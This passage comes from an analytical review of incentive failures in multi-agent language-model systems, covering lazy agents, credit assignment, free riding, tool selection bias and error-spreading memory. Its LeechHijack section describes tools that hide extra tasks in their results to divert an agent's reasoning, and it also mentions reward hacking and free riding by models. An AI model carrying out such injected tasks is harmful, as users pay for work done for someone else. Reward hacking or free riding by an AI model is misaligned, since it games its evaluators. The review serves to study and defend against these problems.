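Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to one term in ReMA's training formula. The formula divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns, so that long discussions do not dominate training. Their theorem concerns two attempts that begin identically and end with the same reward, one after *T*<sub>S</sub> turns and the other after a larger number, *T*<sub>L</sub>. Let *Z*<sub>S</sub> and *Z*<sub>L</sub> be the sizes of the update that one turn would cause before the division. The ratio between the actual updates is then

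(*Z*<sub>S</sub>/*T*<sub>S</sub>) / (*Z*<sub>L</sub>/*T*<sub>L</sub>) = (*T*<sub>L</sub>/*T*<sub>S</sub>) / κ, where κ = *Z*<sub>L</sub>/*Z*<sub>S</sub>.

Suppose the short attempt takes 2 turns and the long one 6. If their undivided updates are equal (κ = 1), each turn of the short attempt has three times as much effect on the model as each turn of the long one. The short attempt keeps its advantage unless the long attempt's undivided update is at least three times as large. Attempts with blank or copied replies had fewer turns during the first 20 training steps, so the researchers conclude that the division favours laziness.

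The calculation gives the correct sizes for the updates, but the conclusion also depends on their direction. When both attempts succeed and have an advantage of +1, the short one receives an update of +1/2 per turn and the long one +1/6, so training favours the short one. When both fail and have an advantage of −1, the updates are −1/2 and −1/6, so training discourages the short one more. The November 2025 text of the paper instead says that the shorter attempt receives the smaller penalty when both advantages are negative, which contradicts the theorem's own inequality. It also differs from the pattern the paper describes in connection with Dr. GRPO, which corrected a similar division by answer length. That division favoured short answers when they were correct and long answers when they were wrong.

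The error matters because the two effects can cancel. Suppose blank replies lead to 2-turn attempts, full replies lead to 6-turn attempts, and both succeed half the time. Blank replies then receive +1/2 and −1/2 equally often, and full replies receive +1/6 and −1/6 equally often. Both average to zero, so training does not consistently favour blank replies. In this simplified case, which like the theorem ignores some of GRPO's safeguards against large updates, the division only makes training react more strongly to short attempts. Blank replies would become more common if short attempts also succeeded more often, or happened to do so early in training. This is plausible, because a long discussion offers more chances to go wrong, but the theorem does not establish it.

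### Correcting the formula and rewarding influence

Removing the division seems to help, whatever the exact mechanism. Dr. MAMR removes it and makes two further changes. The first gives credit for influence. For each reply, the method compares the probability of the step that followed with its probability when the reply is hidden, then averages the result over similar replies in other attempts so that exact wording matters less. The paper calls this "Shapley-inspired", although a true Shapley value averages over combinations of agents rather than similar replies. The calculation takes fairly little compute because the model only processes existing text and never generates new attempts. As printed, the formula gives an influential reply a negative score, presumably because of a sign error, since the reasoning agent's influence rose during training.

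The second change lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. Training rewards a restart if hiding the earlier work makes a correct final answer more likely, or a wrong one less likely. The base model rarely restarted, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples they created with GPT-4o.

They then removed the changes one at a time. The table gives the percentage of problems each version solved and the unweighted average across the four benchmarks.

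| 7-billion-parameter system | AIME24 | AMC23 | Gaokao2023en | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 16.67 | 55.00 | 64.60 | 48.60 | 46.2 |
| ReMA | 13.33 | 50.00 | 57.92 | 42.58 | 41.0 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.00 | 62.50 | 65.20 | 52.34 | 50.0 |
| Dr. MAMR, dividing by turns | 13.33 | 55.00 | 63.64 | 47.85 | 45.0 |
| Dr. MAMR, no influence credit | 13.33 | 52.50 | 63.38 | 45.31 | 43.6 |
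| Dr. MAMR, no restarts | 16.67 | 57.50 | 63.90 | 50.58 | 47.2 |

All three changes appear useful. Without restarts, the two measures against laziness raise the pair's score from well below the single agent's to about one point above it. Much of the remaining lead comes from restarts, which address a separate problem, a model's tendency to stick to its early mistakes. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a 6.67-point difference there is two problems. The scores also don't account for the extra computation that the added turns require.

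Rewarding influence makes it a selection signal, which an agent could exploit by writing something surprising or misleading. Dr. MAMR limits this risk by giving influence a weight of 0.1 alongside the reward for correct answers. The results suggest that this was enough in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

Scoring every turn for quality seems a more direct remedy. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a separate model trained to judge mathematical steps, but training collapsed after about 30 steps. They blame reward hacking, meaning that the agents learned to produce whatever the judge scored highly. However, the printed formula adds the judge's score to the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities, rather than to the reply's advantage. This may be a simpler explanation, since it could destabilise training even with a perfect judge.

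### Difference rewards and what they cost

An older remedy, the difference reward, pays each agent its marginal contribution to the team's reward. If *G* is the team's reward and *G*<sub>−i</sub> is what it would have been without agent *i*, the agent receives

*D*<sub>i</sub> = *G* − *G*<sub>−i</sub>.

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed this approach around 2001. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) contrasts it with methods that keep the team reward and divide the credit inside the learning algorithm.

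Difference rewards reduce noise without changing the agent's goal. In the earlier example, where the team's score is the sum of the agents' contributions, subtracting *G*<sub>−i</sub> removes the teammates' parts exactly, so the agent's reward depends only on its own work. Because *G*<sub>−i</sub> does not depend on what agent *i* does, any change in the agent's behaviour that raises *D*<sub>i</sub> raises *G* by the same amount. The agents' training rewards can also add up to more than the team's, because they are not paid from a real budget.

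It is hard to find out what would have happened without a particular agent. For a team of four, calculating this directly takes five runs of each task instead of one, because the task must be run once with everyone and once without each agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes this as the central tension in training teams of language models, because credit based on this comparison is desirable against free riding but takes too much computation to estimate naively when the agents write long texts.

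*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to save some of this work. The system replays the original run up to the missing agent's first turn. From there the remaining agents write new messages, while the missing agent is either silent or replaced by a fixed model. This choice matters because a mediocre reasoning agent may look valuable compared with silence but worthless compared with an untrained copy of the same model.

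Zhang's survey of credit assignment proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not even show whether an action helped or hurt, so developers can't avoid the extra runs by studying logs more carefully. Suppose a worker can use either of two search engines, always picks one that happens to be working, and always succeeds. The log is the same whether the first engine never fails and the second fails half the time, or the other way round. To find out which choice is better, someone has to restore the same situation and try the other engine.

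Yang and colleagues would use these replays to calculate Shapley values, which can be negative for an agent that lowers the team's score. They have not tested the framework experimentally. One of their arguments for it is that an agent that duplicates a teammate's work would earn almost no credit, but this is wrong when either of two workers could earn the full $10 alone. Whichever joins first adds $10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of $5. Both workers' difference rewards are zero, which shows the redundancy better but undervalues useful backups.

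*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) tested Shapley-based credit in training. Its method, SHARP, combines a shared reward for accuracy with a Shapley-based reward for each agent and a reward for efficient tool use. On average, SHARP improved on single-agent methods by 23.66% and on other multi-agent methods by 14.05%. These gains are for the full method, so they do not show how much the Shapley-based reward contributed.

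Measuring each agent's contribution takes more compute as the team grows. According to Zhang's survey of orchestration traces, Moonshot has reported up to 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5 and 300 for K2.6. Rerunning each task without each of 300 agents in turn would multiply the compute needed for training by about 300. The usual way to avoid this is to train only the planner and freeze the workers' weights, as Moonshot and others do. This prevents the workers from learning to be lazy, but also from learning to be more useful.

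### Teams that do well on a shared reward

Some developers keep the shared reward and give no individual credit. *Avalon-M1* (November 2026) trains every agent on one collective advantage and lets the agents learn their roles. It cites earlier evidence that this can work. In the video game StarCraft, agents that shared weights and trained only on the team reward performed as well as agents trained with more elaborate methods of dividing credit. In a game of hide-and-seek, agents trained in a similar way developed a division of labour.

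These results show that laziness is not inevitable under a shared reward, consistent with the point that noise by itself does not favour idle replies. But a StarCraft unit cannot fight for another unit from across the map, whereas a planning agent like ReMA's, which runs on the same language model as its partner, can easily do all of the reasoning. Laziness seems most likely where one agent can do another's work. Other developers add other incentives to the shared reward. According to *Avalon-M1*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, was trained with the team's reward plus a bonus for collaboration and a penalty for delay.

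### Free riding in public goods games

In ReMA, neither agent had its own payoff or any instruction to save effort. In public goods games, by contrast, each player gains something by contributing less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same language model play such a game for 15 rounds, without training the models for it.

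In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, in this case the game's currency, and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. With *N* agents in a pool, an agent that contributed *c*<sub>i</sub> earned

20 − *c*<sub>i</sub> + 1.6 × (total contributions)/*N*.

If all seven contribute everything to one pool, each earns 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it earns about 47.4 and the other six earn about 27.4 each. The free rider gains more than 15 tokens even though the group's total falls by 12.

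Before contributing, each agent also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group whose members could not. Members of the first group had another 20 tokens for this, and spending one could add one token to another agent's earnings or take three away. Including these tokens, each agent would earn 52 if everyone cooperated fully and 40 if everyone free rode. The agents could not talk to each other, and the game shuffled their identities every round so that none could build a reputation. The prompts gave the rules and recent history but no goal.

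The researchers counted an agent as a free rider in any round in which it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 0% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.34 | 0% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.57 | 29.52% | 1 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.07 | 0% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.28 | 7.24% | 5 |
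| o1-preview | 9.24 | 51.43% | 1 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 69.33% | 5 |

The o1 and o3-mini models are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that such models often struggle to cooperate. The evidence is strong for o1-mini, which behaved largely the same when the researchers changed the game's settings and retold it as a story. It is much weaker for reasoning models in general, because two of the three models with the most free riding were run only once, and o3-mini at low and medium effort mostly kept to a fixed, middling contribution.

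In o1-mini's written reasoning, free riding is the best strategy when nobody can punish it, so this case is closer to deliberate free riding than ReMA's blank replies are. With this strategy, agents in the group of o1-mini copies earned an average of 39.83 tokens per round, slightly less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. GPT-4o agents earned 48.07.

The models that cooperated also did so differently from people. In the human experiment on which the study was based, participants contributed 18.3 tokens on average and used punishment more often than reward. Every language model used reward more often than punishment, and GPT-4o never punished. A group that only rewards may be easy to exploit if one free rider joins it, but the study did not test this because it did not mix models.

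These runs all took place between January and March 2025, on models that are now well out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence of how current models would rank. The game also differs from most agent systems, where a worker cannot keep the tokens it saves. The game becomes relevant when developers give each agent its own budget or profit, or when the agents work for different owners.

### Paying prompted agents for their contribution

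When agents have private payoffs, payments between them can make cooperation worthwhile. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a negotiation procedure for this purpose. Before acting, each agent considers whether its plan helps or harms the others, and asks for or offers a payment accordingly. After the task, the agents estimate what each contributed and negotiate the final shares.

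The simplest example has two agents in a locked room. One loses 1 if it pulls a lever that lets the other leave and earn 10, so it has no reason to pull the lever unless the other pays it. The pair gains 9 in total, and since neither can gain anything alone, each has a Shapley value of 4.5. The agent that leaves therefore pays the other 5.5. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, agents without negotiation consistently failed, and ordinary negotiation worked some of the time. Payments made before acting produced cooperation, but often with an unfair split. The complete procedure brought the shares close to the expected values.

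A harder test was a game in which four heroes had ten turns to defeat a monster. Attacking earned a hero 2 points, while healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks earned only 0.5, although the team needed both. Hua and colleagues report three sets of results for each method at each of three difficulty levels. The team did enough damage to defeat the monster in eight of the nine sets with Shapley-Coop and in none with ordinary negotiation. Across the three sets at the easiest level, the heroes drew 5,100 points of the monster's attacks with Shapley-Coop, compared with 300 with ordinary negotiation. This is good evidence that the payments changed what the agents did, at least in a small game with clear rules.

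The shares are less reliable. Every term in the formula for the final calculation uses an agent's marginal contribution to the full team, whereas a Shapley value would also use its contribution to each smaller team. The result is therefore the difference reward. In the locked-room example, each agent would get 9, for a total of 18, but there is only 9 to divide, so the agents would still have to bargain.

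A third test suggests that bargaining can give agents shares that don't match their contributions. Six agents with the roles of a software company wrote a small program to calculate body mass index, then shared a reward. Hua and colleagues compared the shares with a standard project-management measure of contribution based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. The programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code and received 25%, although its contribution by this measure was between 30.9% and 47.1%. The chief technology officer also received 25%, although its recorded work was two approved decisions, worth between 5.0% and 11.7% by the same measure.

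## Tools that divert an agent's computation

In the experiments so far, the components that gained were part of the system. The owner of an outside tool can also gain, either by charging for each call or by getting the agent to do unrelated work at the user's expense.

### What the user pays for in a tool call

Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A call works as follows:

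1. The scaffold places each tool's name, description and list of parameters in the model's context window. The model does not see the tool's code.
2. The model writes a call, such as a search with a particular query.
3. The scaffold sends the call to the tool's server, often run by the vendor, and receives a result.
4. The scaffold adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the whole conversation again to decide what to do next.

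The tool's price covers only the third step. The model provider bills the user for the reading and reasoning in the fourth, and the cost depends partly on the length of the result. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (2026) reports that the results of 1,465 production tool calls averaged 14,319 tokens before shortening. At the paper's listed price for GPT-5.6 Luna, $0.20 per million input tokens, reading one such result costs about 0.3 cents. The model then rereads the result at every later step, for a tenth of the price if the provider has cached it. If a tool returns twice as much text, the user pays twice as much for the model to read it, and the tool's owner pays none of that cost.

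A result can also give the model more to do, which is often useful. If a page about a battery-recycling plant mentions an annex with capacity figures, the worker should open the annex. But a result can contain a task unrelated to the user's request.

### Why permission checks are not enough

A permission check decides which files, accounts and network addresses a tool may use. In *LeechHijack*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a tool can obtain free reasoning from the agent's model without exceeding these permissions. They write the tool's normal result as *f*(*x*) and the altered result as *f*(*x*) + δ, where δ is an extra task for the model. Both travel through the channel that every tool needs to return results, and the model carries out δ with permissions it already has.

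Stricter permissions would not solve this, because a tool is useless if its results cannot influence the model's reasoning. The researchers also tried two scanners that check tools for security problems. One raised a single warning, a false alarm about the arithmetic symbols in a calculator's description. The other gave the same number of warnings for the altered tools as for the originals.

### What the diverted reasoning cost

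The altered tools in the experiment did their stated jobs but also had the agent answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. The tool's owner received the answers, and the user paid for the tokens used to produce them. The users' own tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested four model families locally in OpenManus, an open-source agent program. They then tested DeepSeek in three deployments: fully local, fully in the cloud, and a hybrid with tools on remote servers. The changes in total tokens below are calculated from their averages.

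| Model, running locally | Success on extra tasks (GAIA) | Tokens per extra task (GAIA) | Change in total tokens, GAIA | Change in total tokens, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 67.91% | 8,888 | +8.5% | +2.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.00% | 5,149 | −9.8% | +50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 75.61% | 5,919 | +24.0% | +40.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43.62% | 5,994 | −7.9% | +22.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of 77.25% is for DeepSeek alone, averaged over the three types of deployment and both sets of user tasks. Success appears to mean a correct answer, since the researchers compare the rate with the 87.10% that DeepSeek's developer reports for MMLU. If so, the tool's owner got correct answers about 89% as often as they would by asking the model directly.

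The other headline figure, 18.62%, is the average token use of an extra task relative to an ordinary request. It does not measure the rise in the user's total token use, since one run can include several extra tasks. The total fell in two of the eight comparisons above, although the extra work cannot have saved tokens by itself. The agents took different routes through the users' tasks, and token use varies widely between runs anyway. This variation also makes the tokens added by the extra tasks hard to detect statistically.

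When a tool gives an agent an extra task, the user loses far more than the tool's owner gains, because much of the cost comes from rereading the conversation. Suppose the task uses 8,000 tokens and the model costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The user pays at least 2.4 cents. The owner could have sent the same question directly to the model for about 0.2 cents, using perhaps 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens.

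The agents mostly still completed the users' own tasks. Across the four families, completion rates rose in 14 combinations of tool category and task set, fell in 13 and stayed the same in one, as one would expect if the diversion made no difference. The exception was DeepSeek in Pydantic-AI, one of two hybrid agents. Its completion rate fell in six of seven combinations, and the average change was a drop of about 12 percentage points. Many of these samples are small, but the result does not fit the paper's conclusion that the effect on users' tasks is negligible.

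Whether such a tool counts as an exploiting component depends on whether the tool is assessed as a whole or the added task is assessed alone. A calculator that raises the success rate by two percentage points on tasks worth $10 adds 20 cents per task and diverts 2.4 cents, so the tool as a whole has a positive marginal contribution. The added task alone has a negative marginal contribution and benefits an outside owner, so it qualifies as an exploiting component. This outside benefit also distinguishes it from the attacks in MITRE's *Agentic Resource Consumption*, which only need to waste the agent's budget.

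### How wording wins use

A vendor can also profit without diverting any reasoning if models choose its tool over similar ones. According to OpenAI's *User Interaction*, the company's software for apps in ChatGPT uses tool descriptions and past usage to decide which apps to bring up, so an early lead in usage may grow.

Models choose some tools much more often than others that do the same job. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 1,000 requests, each with five interchangeable tools, and rotated the order so that every tool came first once. They measured bias as the share of choices that would have to move for all five tools to be used equally. For example, if the shares were 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, the bias would be 30%. The models' bias ranged from 25% to 37%.

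The best predictor of a tool's share was how closely its description resembled the request, but together the seven features the researchers measured explained less than 40% of the variation. Training may explain some of the rest. When the researchers further trained a small Qwen model on text full of references to one tool, that tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

A tool can legitimately attract more use by having a better description. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took ten groups of five real MCP servers with similar functions and rewrote one server's description in each group. They corrected errors, stated clearly what the server did and documented its inputs and outputs. Models chose the rewritten server 72% of the time, compared with the 20% expected by chance. They measured only which server the models chose, but an accurate description probably also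 helps a model use a tool correctly.

Praise in a tool's description has a similar effect, even though it gives the model no information. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools, one of which had phrases such as "world-class" added to its description. Four kinds of praise together raised how often the models chose that tool by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification had no more effect than a single superlative.

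Wang also tested whether praise could lead a model to choose a tool that couldn't do the task. It never did when the tool covered the wrong region or language. When the tool's numerical limit was too low, praise increased how often nano chose it from 16% to 51%, and how often mini chose it from 0% to 21%. The worst results came from a request involving a 300 MB file, where one tool accepted files up to 5 MB and the other up to 2 GB. Nano chose the inadequate tool 50% of the time without praise and 80% with it. These figures are provisional because Wang separated the two kinds of limit only after seeing the data, and the check that the praise contained no factual claims is unfinished.

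Larger and more recent models are also sensitive to small details. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, tested five models in August and September 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They gave the models two email tools that differed only in the name of one parameter. Renaming "to" as "recipient_id" cut a tool's share of selections to between 1% and 10%, whereas "receiver" left it between 35% and 51%. The researchers suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identifier rather than an email address.

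A clear difference in function could override such preferences. When the request asked to copy someone else and only one tool had a field for this, all five models chose that tool every time. But when the tool with the field also used "recipient_id", three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of cases. The experiment did not run the tools, but a tool without the field could not have met the request.

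The order in which tools are listed also affects which one a model uses. Faghih and colleagues found that, when given two identical tools, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Wang found a similar preference for the first tool in most models, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second.

Vendors have good reason to add praise even if none of them ends up benefiting. In Wang's model of a registry with two tools, adding praise is each vendor's best choice whatever the other does, unless writing it costs most of what the vendor earns from an equal share of the calls. If both add it, they split the calls equally again, and each is worse off by the cost of writing the praise.

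### When the favoured tool is worse or dearer

Suppose a research system has one search tool, A, and its developers add a second, B. Let *s* be the share of tasks on which the model chooses B, *p* each tool's success rate, *c* its cost per task including the reading, and *b* the value of a solved task. B's marginal contribution is

*s* × [*b* × (*p*<sub>B</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub>) − (*c*<sub>B</sub> − *c*<sub>A</sub>)].

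The wording of B's description affects *s*, but the bracketed term determines whether choosing B helps or harms. In the invented cases below, A costs $0.10 per task and solves 80% of tasks, a solved task is worth $10, and praise in B's description leads the model to choose B 90% of the time. Using A alone scores $7.90 per task.

| Tool B | Success | Cost | Score with both tools | B's marginal contribution |
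|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to A | 80% | $0.10 | $7.90 | $0.00 |
| Dearer | 80% | $0.30 | $7.72 | −$0.18 |
| Worse | 74% | $0.10 | $7.36 | −$0.54 |
| Better and dearer | 84% | $0.30 | $8.08 | +$0.18 |

When the tools are identical, praise only moves income from one vendor to another. B is an exploiting component only in the two middle cases. As the last case shows, a higher price alone doesn't make a tool an exploiting component, since better results can justify it.

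A biased choice also makes the better tool look less valuable than it is. When B is worse, removing A lowers the score only from $7.36 to $7.30, so A seems to be worth $0.06 per task, but each task that moves from B to A gains $0.60.

Most of the experiments on wording cover only the first row. Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a task, provide evidence that real alternatives differ in quality. One marketplace lists more than 4 million, according to *Skill-Composer* (2026). *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) compared five marketplace skills for each of 23 tasks, using three combinations of model and scaffold. Success rates differed among the five skills in 27 of the 69 comparisons. Some highly ranked skills matched the task's topic but left important steps for the agent to work out. The study did not test whether persuasive wording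 caused the high rankings.

### Keeping cost records for each tool

Developers can start by recording what each tool costs, including the reasoning that follows a call. *ClawTrace* (2026) describes a 6.8-cent run whose record shows that the agent read the same spreadsheet twice, first for 2.1 cents and then, unnecessarily, for 1.8 cents.

Common monitoring software reports all the input tokens of a model call as one number, according to Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) in *Total Cost of Agency*. They measure the tokens that come from stored memory by counting the prompt's tokens with and without that memory and subtracting, which adds about ten milliseconds and costs nothing. The same method would work for the text that a tool returns.

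This would attribute long results to a tool, but not necessarily the reasoning it diverts. The record would have to link each later model call to the result that prompted it. Otherwise, the extra tasks in *LeechHijack* would look like ordinary model use, and the tool might appear to use no computation. Even a complete record would not measure the benefit of a tool's results. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their count does not show what the model would have answered without the added text.

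### Ranking tools by their results

Another response is to rely less on descriptions and more on what happens when agents use a tool. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) first finds ten tools whose descriptions suit the request, then adjusts their ranking after every call. A call counts as a success unless it produces an error or times out, and recent calls count more than older ones. Chen and Liao tested this on a collection of 5,172 tools by simulating the permanent failure of 30% of the tools their test requests needed, excluding the most common ones.

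| Method | Chose a failed tool | Chose the right tool, and it worked |
|---|---|---|
| ToolLLM, an earlier description-based method | 86.2% | 10.5% |
| RATED without feedback | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |
| Excluding a tool after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |

Most of the improvement over ToolLLM came from better matching of descriptions. Feedback accounts for the fall from 19.4% to 2.9%, but excluding any tool that failed once did about as well. That rule would do worse if outages were temporary, since it never retries a failed tool.

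RATED would not catch the tools in *LeechHijack*, which returned valid results, or a search tool that reliably returned poor pages. RATED also still depends heavily on the wording of tool descriptions, because similarity between the request and the description makes up 75% of the final score, and a new tool's starting score depends partly on the length of its description.

Ranking tools by the system score would be better, but it requires a fair comparison. Telling a tool with an 80% success rate from one with 74%, at two standard errors, takes about 780 tasks if the system uses them equally, and about 2,000 if the model chooses the worse tool 90% of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues propose a remedy that would help, in which a small model selects the tools that can do the task and the system then picks one of them at random. The selection step was 99.6% precise, though it missed 11%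 of suitable tools. Random choice is useful for collecting results to rank the tools, but it is a poor permanent policy because it uses good and bad tools equally. In the example with the worse tool, it would raise the score from $7.36 to $7.60, still short of the $7.90 from always using A. When one task uses several tools, developers again face the credit assignment problem.

In the meantime, marketplaces can reduce the effect of wording. In Wang's experiment, nano's rate of choosing the capable tool rose from 49% to 88% when the descriptions listed the tools' limits in separate fields and left out praise. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* already forbid descriptions that try to steer the model towards one plugin over another. But neither measure guarantees that a vendor's factual claims are true.

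### Evidence of what the computation was for

None of these methods directly measures whether a particular piece of reasoning served the user. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to judge this by giving a language model the complete log of a run and asking whether it showed an attack through tool calls. The model detected 60.73% of diverted runs on average and correctly classified 95.10% of normal ones. On OWL, an agent with more complicated logs, it detected fewer than 40% of diverted runs.

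They also asked the judge more directly whether the agent had departed from the user's task and used extra resources. It caught 99.78% of diverted runs but cleared only 19.12% of normal ones. If 100 runs in 10,000 contained diverted work, the judge would flag nearly all of them, along with about 8,000 normal runs. Normal agents also make mistakes and unnecessary calls, so unhelpful reasoning is poor evidence that someone else benefited from it.

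The researchers therefore call for computational provenance, a record of where each piece of computation came from and on whose behalf the agent did it, but they do not build a system that keeps one. Such a record could show that an instruction came from a tool's result rather than from the user. However, the reference to the annex in the battery-recycling example also came from a tool's result, so someone would still have to judge whether an instruction is relevant to the request. OpenAI's rule that tools must return only data relevant to the request requires the same judgment.

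A more informative test would measure the suspicious text's marginal contribution by removing it from the result and rerunning the task from that point. If the answers are just as good over many reruns and the agent uses less computation, the text was not helping the user. Developers could probably rerun only a sample of tasks this way.

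## Shared memory entries that spread and do harm

A tool's result normally affects only the current task. If an agent stores a conclusion from that result in shared memory, the conclusion can also affect later tasks and other agents that read the memory. If the conclusion is wrong, an agent that acts on it may store it again, leaving two copies of the mistake in memory.

### How one entry leads to another

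Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, describe a basic design that many agents use. Each memory entry pairs a past task with what the agent did. The cycle works as follows:

1. The system compares a new task with the stored ones and retrieves the most similar entries, typically between one and four.
2. It puts these entries into the model's context window as examples.
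3. The agent carries out the task.
4. The system decides whether to store the new task, along with what the agent did, as another entry.
5. From time to time, the system deletes some entries.

To compare tasks, the system turns each one into a list of numbers, a vector, and measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) writes an entry's retrieval score as

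score = *w* × cos(*v*<sub>new</sub>, *v*<sub>stored</sub>),

where *w* is a weight for the entry's importance. Conventional systems set *w* to 1 for every entry, so only similarity counts.

An entry can multiply through steps 3 and 4. Suppose a worker in the battery-recycling example once stored the mistaken lesson that press releases state how much a plant processes, when they often state the planned capacity, which may be much higher. On the next question about a plant, the worker retrieves the lesson, copies a figure from a press release, and stores a new account of the same method. If nobody checks the figure, the new entry looks like another success.

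Xiong and colleagues found that agents tend to repeat what they retrieve. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This makes correct entries useful but also lets errors spread.

### A growth rule for entries

Let *N* be the number of entries of one kind and *q* the number of times per week that the system retrieves each of them. Each retrieval leads the agent to write *r* similar entries on average, and the system deletes a fraction *d* of the entries every week. The number a week later is

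*N* × (1 + *q* × *r* − *d*).

The number of harmful entries grows if *q* × *r* is greater than *d*. Their share of the memory grows if they multiply faster than other entries.

| Invented figures | Accurate lesson | Misleading lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 95 | 5 |
| Retrievals per entry per week (*q*) | 0.5 | 2 |
| New entries per retrieval (*r*) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Deleted per week (*d*) | 10% | 10% |
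| Weekly growth | 0% | 30% |
| Entries after ten weeks | 95 | 69 |

The misleading lesson grows from 5% of the memory to 42% only because its wording matches more tasks. The growth eventually stops because the copies compete for the same tasks. If those tasks allow at most 150 retrievals a week, the number of copies levels off at 300, when 30 are added and 30 deleted each week.

The formula has no term for whether an entry helps, so usefulness matters only if the system makes *q*, *r* or *d* depend on it. If the system deleted half of the misleading entries each week, the original five would fall to about two in ten weeks. If a check before storage rejected three quarters of the new misleading entries, *r* would fall to 0.05 and the number would stay at five.

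Some memory systems use retrieval counts directly to select entries. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) favours entries that agents reuse often and have used recently, but penalises those with recorded failures. The scoring in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines how often an entry is accessed with its success and later usefulness. Without the terms for failure and usefulness, a frequently retrieved but harmful entry would meet the test for an exploiting component.

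### A memory that fills with errors by itself

The closest measurement of this process is in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026). Five language models each wrote to and read from a memory, with no attacker involved. The memory began with ten records of one invented fact, nine of which gave a wrong figure. At each of 150 steps, the system retrieved eight records at random, asked the model for the figure and added its answer to the memory, without ever deleting anything.

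Let *f* be the false share of the memory, *n* the number of records, and *g*(*f*) the chance that the model writes a false answer. The average change in *f* at each step is then about

(*g*(*f*) − *f*) / *n*.

The share of false entries in the memory tends to rise if the model writes false answers more often than they already occur there. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with a mostly false memory, 39 with a mostly true one, and 8 in between. Few ended in between because models copied the error more readily when they retrieved more copies of it. When the researchers replaced the model with coin flips that did not depend on the memory, up to 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle range. Larger models also had this problem, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended with a mostly false memory in all 20 runs.

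These rates do not carry over directly to ordinary memories, which retrieve records by similarity. Switching to similarity-based retrieval lowered the share of runs that ended with mostly false records by 50 percentage points when one record in ten was false at the start, but raised it by about 7 points when nine in ten were false.

### Stored mistakes in ordinary use

Xiong and colleagues tested different rules for storing and deleting entries on three agents, mostly running GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networked devices. The table gives the success rate, with the final number of entries in brackets.

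| What the system stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Every task | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| Tasks that a language model approved | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Tasks with correct results | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
| Tasks with correct results, minus entries that later led to poor ones | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |

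Storing everything was clearly worse than storing nothing for two of the agents. To test whether errors were responsible, the researchers reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored paths with correct ones. The agent performed better with the correct paths, and the gap widened over time when the system stored every task.

The last two rows rely on an answer key, which a deployed agent rarely has. When a language model judged the results instead, deleting entries with poor results cut the network agent's accuracy from 60.67% to 53.08%. Deleting entries based on a weak judge's ratings can therefore do more harm than keeping them.

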